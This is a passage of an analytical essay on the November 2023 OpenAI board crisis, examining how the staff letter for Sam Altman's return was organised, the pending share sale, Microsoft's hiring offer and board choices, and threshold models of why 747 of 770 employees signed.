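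It is unclear how early this was. Field puts some of the messages at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday, including those in which Murati said the board wanted a "rando twitch guy" (Shear) as chief executive. These times are probably from another time zone, because Nadella had already publicly welcomed Shear at 11:53 p.m. on Sunday, San Francisco time. If Altman asked about the letter before Nadella's post, some version of it existed before Microsoft publicly offered anyone a job.

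Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time. "It seems so," she wrote. "Ilya signed our petition." "Our" could mean the executives or the whole staff. Either way, Murati was tracking who signed and telling OpenAI's largest investor about a signature before she could be sure the board would resign.

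The letter's choice of new directors also points to influence from above. The signatories suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, and testimony links both men to Altman. McCauley said in her deposition that Altman had proposed Taylor for the board months earlier. She recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict when D'Angelo interviewed him. Toner said that Altman had wanted Hurd to rejoin the board, and had suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's political campaign. He dropped the donation after she, McCauley and D'Angelo called it inappropriate.

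Hundreds of employees are unlikely to have settled on these two names by themselves. Hurd was a former director and an obvious choice, but few people outside the boardroom would have known that Altman favoured Taylor. Someone close to Altman or to the board's search probably suggested the names. GeekWire reported that Altman was also discussing directors that month in a text thread with Microsoft's Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, where Scott gave one candidate a "strong, strong no".

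### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react to Altman's departure. A newspaper had reported that he expected employees to cheer. He denied this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

This is a striking mistake from a co-founder who had worked there for eight years. It suggests that Altman's standing with the staff was not obvious even to his closest colleagues, or that the staff acted less out of affection for him than out of concern about how he had been dismissed and what might happen to the company. It also helps explain why the directors prepared so little for what followed.

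When a lawyer asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At trial he gave the same reason for signing the staff letter. He did not say that he had come to trust Altman or that the memo was wrong. He said that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

The threat to leave therefore changed at least one director's mind, though perhaps before the letter could. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. The staff letter refers to that conversation, so the meeting took place before the letter was finished. The signatures later made the executives' prediction believable.

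With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the other three could still outvote Sutskever after he signed the letter. But Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman and whose concerns had started the process, now wanted the decision reversed. Murati evidently thought his change of position mattered more than the vote count.

### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever also testified that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors considered a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner told the directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei.

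Sutskever said that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks lasted "extremely briefly". He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, though he could not definitely recall anyone arguing for it.

Sutskever's account calls for caution because he had opposed the merger, was recalling it two years later, and was answering OpenAI's lawyer, who had just asked several questions establishing Toner's links to people at Anthropic. His uncertainty about who made the first approach matters because seeking out a competitor would reflect very differently on the directors than listening to an offer.

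If the outline is right, though, the directors were briefly willing to discuss placing OpenAI under the leadership of a rival, Anthropic, and did not tell staff so in their public statements. Knowing about the talks would have given employees another reason to sign the letter and executives a powerful argument for collecting signatures. The letter does not mention Anthropic, which suggests that the organisers either did not know about the talks or chose not to mention them.

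### What staff knew when they signed

Ordinary employees had very little information about the board's case. They had the one-sentence explanation of 17 November and Lightcap's assurance that there had been no malfeasance. On Sunday the directors added that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example.

The memo was secret. Sutskever said he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI, except possibly Murati, before sending it to the directors. Even Microsoft's leaders seem to have been guessing. Scott emailed colleagues on the Sunday morning with the leaders' "best understanding", which began with Sutskever being increasingly at odds with Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published its opening lines.

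Murati knew far more. She had supplied the screenshots, and during the negotiations she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Yet she was the first to sign a letter complaining of a lack of written evidence. The complaint may have been literally true, if the directors only spoke to the executives and gave them nothing on paper, but it was misleading coming from her because some of the written evidence had come from her. Most of the people who signed below her presumably did not know this.

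The letter also omitted Murati's reluctance to serve as interim chief executive on the board's terms. The signatories condemned the directors for replacing her, but if Toner's account is right, her reluctance was part of the reason the directors looked for somebody else.

The directors share the blame. They had a list of incidents and could have told staff about several of them, such as the undisclosed ownership of the startup fund, without exposing Murati or Sutskever as a source, but they chose to say almost nothing. As late as 2025, Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* still treated the reasons as news and asked whether it would have mattered if people had known them at the time.

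Knowing the case against Altman might not have changed many employees' minds. Sutskever, who wrote it, and Murati, who supplied most of his material, knew it better than any other employees, and both signed the letter because they thought the danger to the company outweighed the complaints. But they also had large personal stakes in OpenAI's survival and wanted to make up for their part in the crisis. With the same knowledge, some of their colleagues might still have signed, while others might have asked for an investigation first or for a different chief executive. The letter offered only one remedy, and staff had no way to judge whether it was the right one.

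### Steered from above, or willing?

This evidence rules out a purely spontaneous revolt. But organisers need people who are at least partly willing, and several signs suggest the staff were. Three researchers had already resigned on the first day. That weekend, hundreds of employees joined an online campaign, posting hearts in support of Altman or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Posting a heart takes little effort, and some may have done it because their colleagues were doing it, but nobody has produced a message in which an executive threatened a colleague for refusing to take part.

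Murati's texts to Nadella are more revealing. On Monday morning she asked him to publicly support the OpenAI team, because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. If she had been in full command of the staff, she would not have needed to worry about where they went. She was trying to keep together people who had other offers and might leave separately, and the letter gave them a reason to wait and move as a group.

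In 2017, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI, he told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed in an email, reproduced in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), arguing that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". They were right about individuals, since the directors did not give way when Brockman resigned on the first evening or when the three researchers did.

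The threat to resign became serious only when nearly all employees made it together, which took coordination. In November 2023 the executives could organise this within hours, because they had the staff's attention, direct access to the directors and contacts at Microsoft, which was ready to hire everyone. They helped because they wanted Altman back. Employees who wanted to remove him, or to support the directors, would have had to find one another and agree on demands without that help.

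## Financial records: the share sale and Microsoft's offer

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees were a few weeks from being able to sell some of their equity at about three times the price of the previous spring. Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft then offered jobs to those who wanted to leave with him, which reduced what they would lose if the directors refused to give way.

### The share sale

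OpenAI was not publicly traded, so staff could sell their equity only when investors offered to buy it. In such a purchase, called a tender offer, the money goes to the sellers, not the company. OpenAI's employees were technically selling profit participation units, though nearly everyone called them shares.

The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer. Clark, in *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*, reported that the price valued the company at $80 billion or more, over 60 times its annualised revenue. Later reports put the valuation at $86 billion. Staff had last sold shares around April, at a valuation of $27 billion according to Clark, or about $29 billion according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2024). Units worth $1 million at the spring price would have sold for about $3 million in the autumn.

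The Information reported that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and conceivably more, from employees and other holders. That was far less than OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The average for current staff was probably lower, since former employees and outside investors could sell too. Long-serving or senior people would have had much more to sell than recent hires.

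Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, estimated that the units of key employees would have been worth more than $10 million. They are analysts of the computer chip industry and did not explain how they reached this figure. The best available description for typical staff is vaguer. Best of AI, a site that summarised a Business Insider report, mentioned "millions of dollars in equity at stake" but did not specify for how many people.

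The offer was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. According to Shontell, it was due to end in early December and investors had not yet wired the money. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they now expected either no sale or a lower price. An update to the same article reported that by Saturday night the sale appeared safe, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. People following the sale were therefore linking it to Altman's return more than a day before the staff letter became public.

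The South China Morning Post reported that on Monday Thrive was still pressing ahead with the deal, assuming it could get Altman back to OpenAI. Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Much of this reporting came from unnamed people, and investors who wanted Altman back had good reason to let staff and directors believe that the money depended on him. The claim is still plausible, because Thrive had agreed a price for a company with its leaders and researchers in place and had not yet paid.

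Other trading in OpenAI's equity gives some independent support. In the week before the dismissal, sellers offered blocks of private shares at prices valuing the company at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on the Friday, with hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions pending, according to the same South China Morning Post report.

OpenAI's managers had the investors in mind. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made his first call on the day of the dismissal to Joshua Kushner, Thrive's founder, according to Fortune (2023). Thrive had invested nearly $130 million in OpenAI earlier that year, before it agreed to lead the share purchase, so it stood to lose on both that investment and the new deal.

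The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. At the end of November, CNBC cited two people familiar with the sale as saying that it still valued OpenAI at around $86 billion (reposted by Newsio, 2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion in February. The crisis thus delayed the sale by about two months and, as far as the headline valuation shows, lost the sellers no money. Nobody can know what they would have received under Shear, but it would probably have been much less and might have been nothing.

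### Sutskever's equity

Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, though he was among those with the most to lose. His lawyer stopped him from saying in his deposition what his equity was worth. At the 2026 trial, he put his stake at about $7 billion, The American Bazaar reported.

Sutskever's stake was worth far less in 2023. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that OpenAI's value had reached $852 billion by the trial, which is about ten times the 2023 price. If his stake had grown only in line with the company, it would have been worth around $700 million when he voted to dismiss Altman. This estimate is crude because new investment and the 2025 restructuring changed what each holder owned.

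We would expect him to deny a financial motive whether or not he had one. His vote for the dismissal, only weeks before the sale was due to close, gives the denial some support. But he had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal, so he may not have realised that his vote put the sale at risk. He almost certainly knew this by the time he changed sides.

### Microsoft RAI Inc.

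Microsoft began preparing an alternative for Altman the day after his dismissal. GeekWire reconstructed the preparations from more than 200 court documents, including timestamped text messages.

At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk, writing, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith wrote that the legal work was finished for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and that lawyers would file the papers when the Washington state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then put money into the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", Smith wrote, and Altman replied "kk".

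This was about 32 hours after the directors had told Altman he was fired, and more than a day before Nadella publicly announced that he was hiring him. Altman therefore knew that Microsoft had a place for him when he went through Sunday's negotiations and when he asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. In the text GeekWire quoted, Smith wrote about supporting Altman and did not promise every employee a job. But Microsoft didn't need a new subsidiary to hire one man, and its cost estimate was for a whole team.

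### The $25 billion estimate

Microsoft calculated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. According to GeekWire, this would have matched employees' compensation and their unvested equity (equity OpenAI had granted but they had not yet stayed long enough to earn). The American Bazaar described it a little more broadly, as covering salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations" for Altman, his leadership team and many employees.

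Dividing $25 billion by 770 employees gives about $32 million each. This is not a salary, since much of the sum was equity, which employees normally earn over several years. The sum also reflected OpenAI's high valuation that autumn, $86 billion, of which $25 billion is 29 per cent. The average does not show how unequal such packages are. For illustration, if the 70 most senior people had accounted for half the total, the other 700 would have averaged about $18 million.

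Microsoft's $25 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with the outside estimate. Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to give packages of $10 million or more to people who had been at OpenAI for several years. If all 770 employees had received $10 million, the total would have been $7.7 billion, less than a third of Microsoft's figure. Either the analysts' minimum was far too low for senior staff, or Microsoft included costs that the published descriptions leave out. The $25 billion was an internal estimate of what a hiring plan might cost, and no employee had a contract for a share of it.

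Employees had only loose assurances from Microsoft. Their staff letter cited a promise of positions for everyone. On Monday Nadella said that OpenAI's employees were in the process of coming on board, but did not explain what that meant, according to The Decoder (2023). Microsoft had also agreed verbally to match their pay, according to Best of AI's summary, though staff doubted it would do so in full, especially for equity.

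If GeekWire's description is exact, the plan had another gap. Matching unvested equity would have replaced what employees expected to earn in future, but not the units they had already earned, which might have become nearly worthless once most of the staff had left. Shontell noted on the Monday that employees also had a lot to lose if they followed Altman to Microsoft.

An employee comparing the outcomes on money alone would have seen something like this:

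| Outcome | Share sale | Later pay and equity |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns to OpenAI | Goes ahead at about $86 billion | Much as before |
| Altman stays away, staff remain | Probably collapses, or the price falls | OpenAI pay, with units that might lose most of their value |
| Staff follow Altman to Microsoft | Probably collapses | Matching pay and some replacement equity, if Microsoft keeps its word |

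Altman's return was the best of the three outcomes for anyone with units to sell. For many employees, Microsoft's offer made moving there better than staying at OpenAI without him, so they had less reason to back down if the directors refused their demands.

### What else Microsoft held

Altman could have started a new company instead, and Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's investors, had suggested he would fund one. But Patel and Nishball thought a new company would have struggled to get enough computing power to build a successor to GPT-4 before Google or Anthropic did. Microsoft already had the computers. The two analysts also believed Microsoft was on course to give OpenAI more computing power than their contracts required, and could redirect the surplus to Altman's new team without breaching those contracts.

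Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft held an exclusive licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI could still sell its own. It also reported that Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's "know-how" and to place 20 of its own employees inside the company. According to Patel and Nishball, Microsoft could also use the weights of GPT-4, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A team that moved to Microsoft could have continued from GPT-4 without rebuilding it.

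The investment agreement also gave Microsoft a say in some decisions. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire quoted, these "Major Decisions" included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. They required approval from investors who had together contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. A Microsoft executive testified that the approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, so some version of them was probably in force in November 2023. If so, Microsoft could have obstructed the merger with Anthropic that the directors briefly discussed. It had no such right over the dismissal of a chief executive.

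Microsoft may not yet have paid OpenAI all the money it had promised. The Irish Times said it had "pledged" up to $13 billion, and Shontell thought it might still owe billions, but neither gave the unpaid amount. Patel and Nishball added that most of the investment was in computing credits. Without Altman, OpenAI would therefore have depended for much of its remaining funding on the company that was hiring its staff. Microsoft may have had to honour its contracts with OpenAI, but it had no obligation to do more than they required.

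Yet Microsoft also had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed. In January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. Absorbing the team would have cost nearly twice the original investment and put most of that return in doubt. This makes it easier to believe Nadella's deposition testimony that hiring everyone "was definitely not my preferred thing".

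### Nadella's explanation

Nadella testified at the trial on 11 May 2026. Asked why he had stepped in, he said, "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Field and Lopatto (2026) recorded a fuller version, in which he wanted to keep the band that had created the technology "one way or the other". He evidently cared more about keeping these people within Microsoft's reach than about which company employed them.

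He said people had begun leaving and were talking about setting up a new company. He did not want that, nor did he want Google or Musk's xAI to recruit employees. In his deposition he called their going to the competition "the worst outcome". An email from that weekend gives some support for his fear. Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Scott was probably relying on what the two men or their allies had told him, but he was writing to colleagues rather than testifying to a jury.

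Nadella also pointed to the businesses that were using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and in products such as its Copilot assistant, and that wanted to know whether these would keep working. That week he told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which Musk's lawyer presented as a boast about control. Nadella said he had been describing technology. Microsoft's computers were below OpenAI, products such as Copilot were above it, and the interface through which customers used the models was around it. He said he had wanted to reassure everyone that their services would survive even if OpenAI did not.

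This is a reasonable account of why a supplier's chief executive would act quickly. GeekWire reported that he also testified he had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Customers depended on Microsoft in turn, so doing nothing would have been reckless. His claim that he wanted to help the directors "get control of their own employees" is less convincing, because offering all those employees another job had the opposite effect.

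Toner said as much under oath. Luciano-Adams reported her testimony that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She thought it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had a reason to blame outside pressure for her defeat, since the alternative explanation is that she and her colleagues handled the dismissal badly. But she knew the board's reasoning at first hand, and her account is what one would expect from directors who had doubted that staff had anywhere to go.

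Nadella may have wanted only to protect Microsoft's customers and its investment in OpenAI. His offer still weakened the directors and helped Altman in his negotiations with them.

### Microsoft and the new directors

Microsoft's executives also helped choose the people who would oversee Altman. The first public version of the Tuesday 21 November text thread between Altman, Nadella, Scott and Smith hid the names of candidates who did not join the board, but GeekWire obtained an unredacted copy during the trial.

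Scott gave his "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years. Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Scott and Smith proposed several other business figures.

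By evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith was unhappy about Summers, whom he considered clever but "so mercurial", and warned Altman that Summers would be deciding his future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. Altman later thanked the three men and promised "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

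GeekWire called this something close to a "shadow veto". That description fits Greene and Gordon, whose names went no further, but not Summers, who joined despite Smith's objection. Nobody Microsoft's executives suggested was on the initial board. Altman's reluctance about Summers also suggests that he was accepting a compromise with the opposing directors, who had to agree to any new board.

Nadella said in his defence that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones. Both points are correct, but the main objection remains that a chief executive was asking his company's largest investor to approve the people who would supervise him. Although the directors could legally ignore Microsoft, in practice they were negotiating with Altman, who was checking each proposal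 with Microsoft first, while Microsoft was ready to hire their staff.

The choice of candidates also reflected Microsoft's view of what had gone wrong. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella replied that he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Employees had asked in their letter for new independent directors, but nothing published from this thread shows Altman or Microsoft consulting them about whom to choose. Their threat to leave strengthened Altman's bargaining position, which he used in a conversation that excluded nearly all of them.

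No court has decided whether Microsoft behaved wrongly. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his main claims too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable purpose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed those claims.

### Would the staff have gone?

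Many employees apparently did not want to work for Microsoft. According to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report, their threat to move there was "largely a bluff", and staff saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic. Wccftech attributed the word "bluff" to a former employee and reported that staff were relieved when they did not have to move. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) added that employees feared losing money.

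These three accounts all repeat the same Business Insider article, so they amount to one source. The people it quoted were anonymous and spoke after they had won, when it was easy to say that they had never meant to join a company they looked down on. Still, their claim is unsurprising, since moving to Microsoft was much less appealing than getting Altman back. People can dislike a fallback and still take it if they must.

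The move would also have been difficult. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's finished models, but Patel and Nishball were unsure whether the new team could legally use the data and code behind them. They estimated that a team without these would lose four to six months. Any employees on visas tied to OpenAI would have needed a new sponsor. Microsoft would have had to settle hundreds of pay packages. Its own employees were already angry about the promise to match OpenAI's pay, because Microsoft had recently cut jobs and frozen salaries.

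But employees had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. In *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, Jones (2023) described Benioff and Nadella as leading a "feeding frenzy". InformationWeek's *Weekend OpenAI Drama Ends with Huge Microsoft Power Play* reported that the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead expected Amazon, Google and Facebook to join in. Murati was so worried about losing researchers to rivals that she asked Nadella for help.

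So employees could have been partly bluffing about joining Microsoft but serious about leaving OpenAI. The directors had to worry about the departures themselves, because it would have made little difference to OpenAI whether its best researchers went to Microsoft, Google or a new company of Altman's. Losing even a quarter of the staff could have been crippling if those were the people who knew how to train the models.

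Employees did not all have the same options. Salesforce wanted researchers, and presumably most of the other companies did too. Staff in OpenAI's finance or recruitment team had fewer rival offers, so Microsoft's assurance of a job for every employee may have mattered most to them. A mass departure to Microsoft would probably have begun with Altman, Brockman and the researchers closest to them. How many others followed would have depended on what Microsoft put in writing.

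### Money and motive

The share sale gave almost every employee with units to sell a reason to want Altman back, but even someone who stood to gain $2 million may have signed out of loyalty to colleagues. Someone with nothing to sell may still have signed to protect a future payout.

Records of each person's holdings would be of limited help in judging whether money was decisive. If it was, employees with large holdings should have signed more often than those with small ones, but about 97 per cent of the staff signed, so there is almost no difference to find. Recent hires with little or nothing to sell must also have signed in large numbers, unless OpenAI had hardly any. The immediate payout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole letter, although everyone could have feared losing a well-paid job at a collapsing company.

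The people who acted first provide the clearest evidence of motives other than money. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned on the Friday, weeks before the sale was due to close and before Nadella had sent Altman his "one idea". They could surely have found well-paid work elsewhere, but if they had cared mainly about the sale, they would have done better to wait.

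## Staff accounts and formal models: what the signatures reveal

About 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees, 747 out of 770, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. They added their names to a list that others could read, while Altman was negotiating to become their boss again. The count measures how many people were willing to sign under those conditions. It is weaker evidence that nearly everyone wanted him back than the same result in a secret ballot would be.

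Nobody appears to have published a survey of employees' private opinions from that week. The available sources are testimony from a few named people, anonymous remarks to reporters, and some general models of how people behave in groups.

### What employees said

The research scientist Noam Brown is the clearest example of a willing signer. In a post that The Guardian quoted, he warned that without Altman and Brockman there would be no OpenAI left to govern, and added, "This is not a civil war." The post is good evidence of his own view, but he was campaigning when he wrote it, so it is poor evidence of what his colleagues thought.

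Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, signed for a different reason. According to the Business Insider report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified for Musk at the 2026 trial that she had signed only because she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood his return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

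Campbell signed a threat to join Microsoft because she did not want everyone to join Microsoft, which makes sense if she expected the threat to work. She also had doubts about the outcome, telling the court that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. Her signature counts towards the 97 per cent just as Brown's does, though she was choosing what she saw as the less bad of two outcomes.

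Campbell had left OpenAI over safety by the time she testified, which gave her a reason to distance herself from the letter. But others with different interests also said they had feared a collapse. Sutskever gave this fear as his reason for signing. Murati has repeated it outside court, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

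Fear for the company is therefore the motive with the best support from named people. That fear was also partly self-fulfilling, because OpenAI was in danger mainly from the possibility that its staff would leave, and each signature made that look more likely. An employee who would happily have worked under a new chief executive on Friday could reasonably have concluded by Monday afternoon that the company would not survive.

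Some employees were thinking about money. According to DailyAI, one told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. Others may simply have been angry that the directors dismissed Altman without warning and would not explain why, even if they had no special affection for him.

Employees who cared most about OpenAI's mission could have supported or opposed the board. They had agreed in writing that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first", Fortune reported in November 2023. Someone who took this commitment seriously might have backed the directors, whose job was to put the mission before profit. Campbell also took it seriously, but she opposed the directors because she thought the mission would fare worse at Microsoft.

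Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff, is the best-known employee who did not sign the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* summarised his reasons. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign, but he objected to details of the letter, especially that it did not call for the new board to be independent. The published text did ask for two "lead independent directors", so he may have meant independence from Altman or seen an earlier draft. He also said there had been pressure to sign.

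The cases of Aschenbrenner and Campbell show that whether people signed is poor evidence of what they thought. Aschenbrenner wanted the directors gone but didn't sign, while Campbell signed despite worrying about who would replace them.

### Pressure from colleagues and fear of Altman

Anonymous employees who spoke to Business Insider in December 2023 also described pressure to sign. Secondhand summaries of that article disagree about how common it was. Best of AI said that "many" employees felt pressured, while Wccftech said only that "others" did. The same reporting said that longtime staff with the most influence and the most money at stake drafted the letter. If that is right, some junior employees heard about the letter from people who could affect their careers.

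Altman and Brockman may also have campaigned among the staff. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". This is weak evidence, because McCauley was repeating secondhand reports and had lost her board seat in the dispute. Even if the calls took place, they would have been persuasion, and an employee who believed the description might have signed willingly.

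Toner made the most serious claim about pressure, in a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. One of the two fears she described among the staff was that OpenAI would be destroyed. Employees had heard that there were only two options, either Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company's destruction. Many didn't want it destroyed, whether because of the share sale, their jobs, their teams or the work itself. Toner said that the choice was false, and the settlement supports her, since it gave Altman less than the first option.

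Toner said that some employees were also afraid of what Altman would do if they opposed him and he won, because they had seen him retaliate against critics or had experienced retaliation themselves. She thought this fear made it very hard for them to speak up once colleagues began calling for his return.

Toner did not name these employees, and she had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which the staff had not freely rejected her. But she had heard complaints about Altman from his own executives, so she was better placed than most outsiders to know whether people feared him. Sutskever's secrecy about his memo fits her account. Murati's experience fits it less well, since she had criticised Altman in writing in 2022 and kept her job. But a senior executive could probably do this with less risk than a recent hire.

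We also have to allow for the possibility that former employees kept grievances to themselves, because they had a strong financial reason to do so for the first six months after the crisis. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. When this became public in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it.

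### How 300 signatures can become 747

If everything Toner said is true, but only of a few dozen people, could so few have affected the total number of signatures? Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) provides the standard way to think about this. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must act before joining in looks better to that person than staying out.

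Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful people with a troublemaker among them. Granovetter argued that we cannot infer individual dispositions from how many people riot.

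A staff letter works in the same way if people look at how many others have signed. Here is an example with invented numbers for 770 employees:

- 300 will sign whatever anyone else does;
- 200 will sign once 300 others have;
- 247 will sign once 490 others have;
- 23 will never sign.

| Stage | 300 sign unconditionally | 299 sign unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 299 |
| After people see the first total | 500 | 299 |
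| After people see the next total | 747 | 299 |
| Final share of staff | 97% | 39% |

In the right-hand column, one of the 300 unconditional signers never signs, and everyone else is unchanged. The group of 200 will sign only once there are 300 signatures, so the letter stops at 299. If all 300 had signed but 11 of the 200 had refused, the total would have stopped at 489, one short of what the group of 247 needed.

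Let N(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. The number of signatures stops growing at the smallest x for which N(x) = x. In the left-hand column, N(0) is 300, N(300) is 500, N(500) is 747 and N(747) is still 747, so signing stops at 747. Granovetter showed that the stopping point can be very sensitive to how widely thresholds vary. In a group of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25, a tiny increase in that variation raised the number of participants from about 6 to nearly 100.

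The total of 747 signatures doesn't show how many people would have signed alone. All 747 might have, or only one, with each of the others waiting to see one more name than the person before had needed.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that only a handful of the signers were keen. Brockman and three researchers had already resigned on the Friday, a much bigger sacrifice than signing, and about 500 people signed the letter overnight or very early on Monday. The speed of the later signatures is weak evidence either way, because it fits both a chain reaction and a few hundred people waking up, reading the letter and agreeing with it.

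Thresholds also show why organisers matter even when most people are willing. An organiser needs to persuade only enough of the 770 employees to reach the next group's threshold. Granovetter also allowed for people giving more weight to some participants than to others, and Murati's name at the top of the list presumably influenced employees more than a stranger's would have.

Some employees may also have inferred from the early signatures that the case against Altman was weak. This would have been a reasonable inference, since Murati, the interim chief executive, and Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, were both asking for him back. But it would have been wrong, because the two had signed for fear of a collapse and still held their complaints. Hundreds of people could have signed sincerely while misunderstanding why the best-informed signers had done so.

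### Public signatures and private opinions

Granovetter's model does not specify whether late joiners agree with what they are joining. The 600th person to sign may have wanted Altman back since Friday but been too nervous to go first, or may privately think his dismissal was right. Signing despite that belief would be what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, which he defined in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) as misrepresenting one's wants because of perceived social pressure.

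In Kuran's account, a person choosing what to say in public weighs the effect on the outcome, the rewards and punishments from other people, and the discomfort of not being truthful. In a large group, one person's effect on the outcome is close to zero, so the choice depends on whether the social penalty for honesty is greater than the discomfort of hiding one's view. As more people take a side in public, the penalty for opposing that side rises, so people with weaker convictions give way too.

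Kuran had used this idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why almost nobody predicted the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Governments there seemed to have solid public support because their opponents hid their views. When a few protests made opposition safer, millions of people switched sides within weeks. Some of them were probably now hiding their views from the winners.

The pressure at OpenAI was far milder, but it probably also changed direction over the weekend. On Friday the directors were in charge and Altman was gone, so the risk lay in opposing the board. By Monday afternoon about nine in ten employees had signed, and the directors could hardly punish them all. Altman would end up running either OpenAI or the Microsoft team that most colleagues were threatening to join. Not signing was safer only if the directors won and enough of the company survived to be worth staying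 for. An employee who privately agreed with the board therefore had very little to gain by not signing.

The early signatures are better evidence of conviction than the late ones, because the last hundred or so people to sign risked almost nothing.

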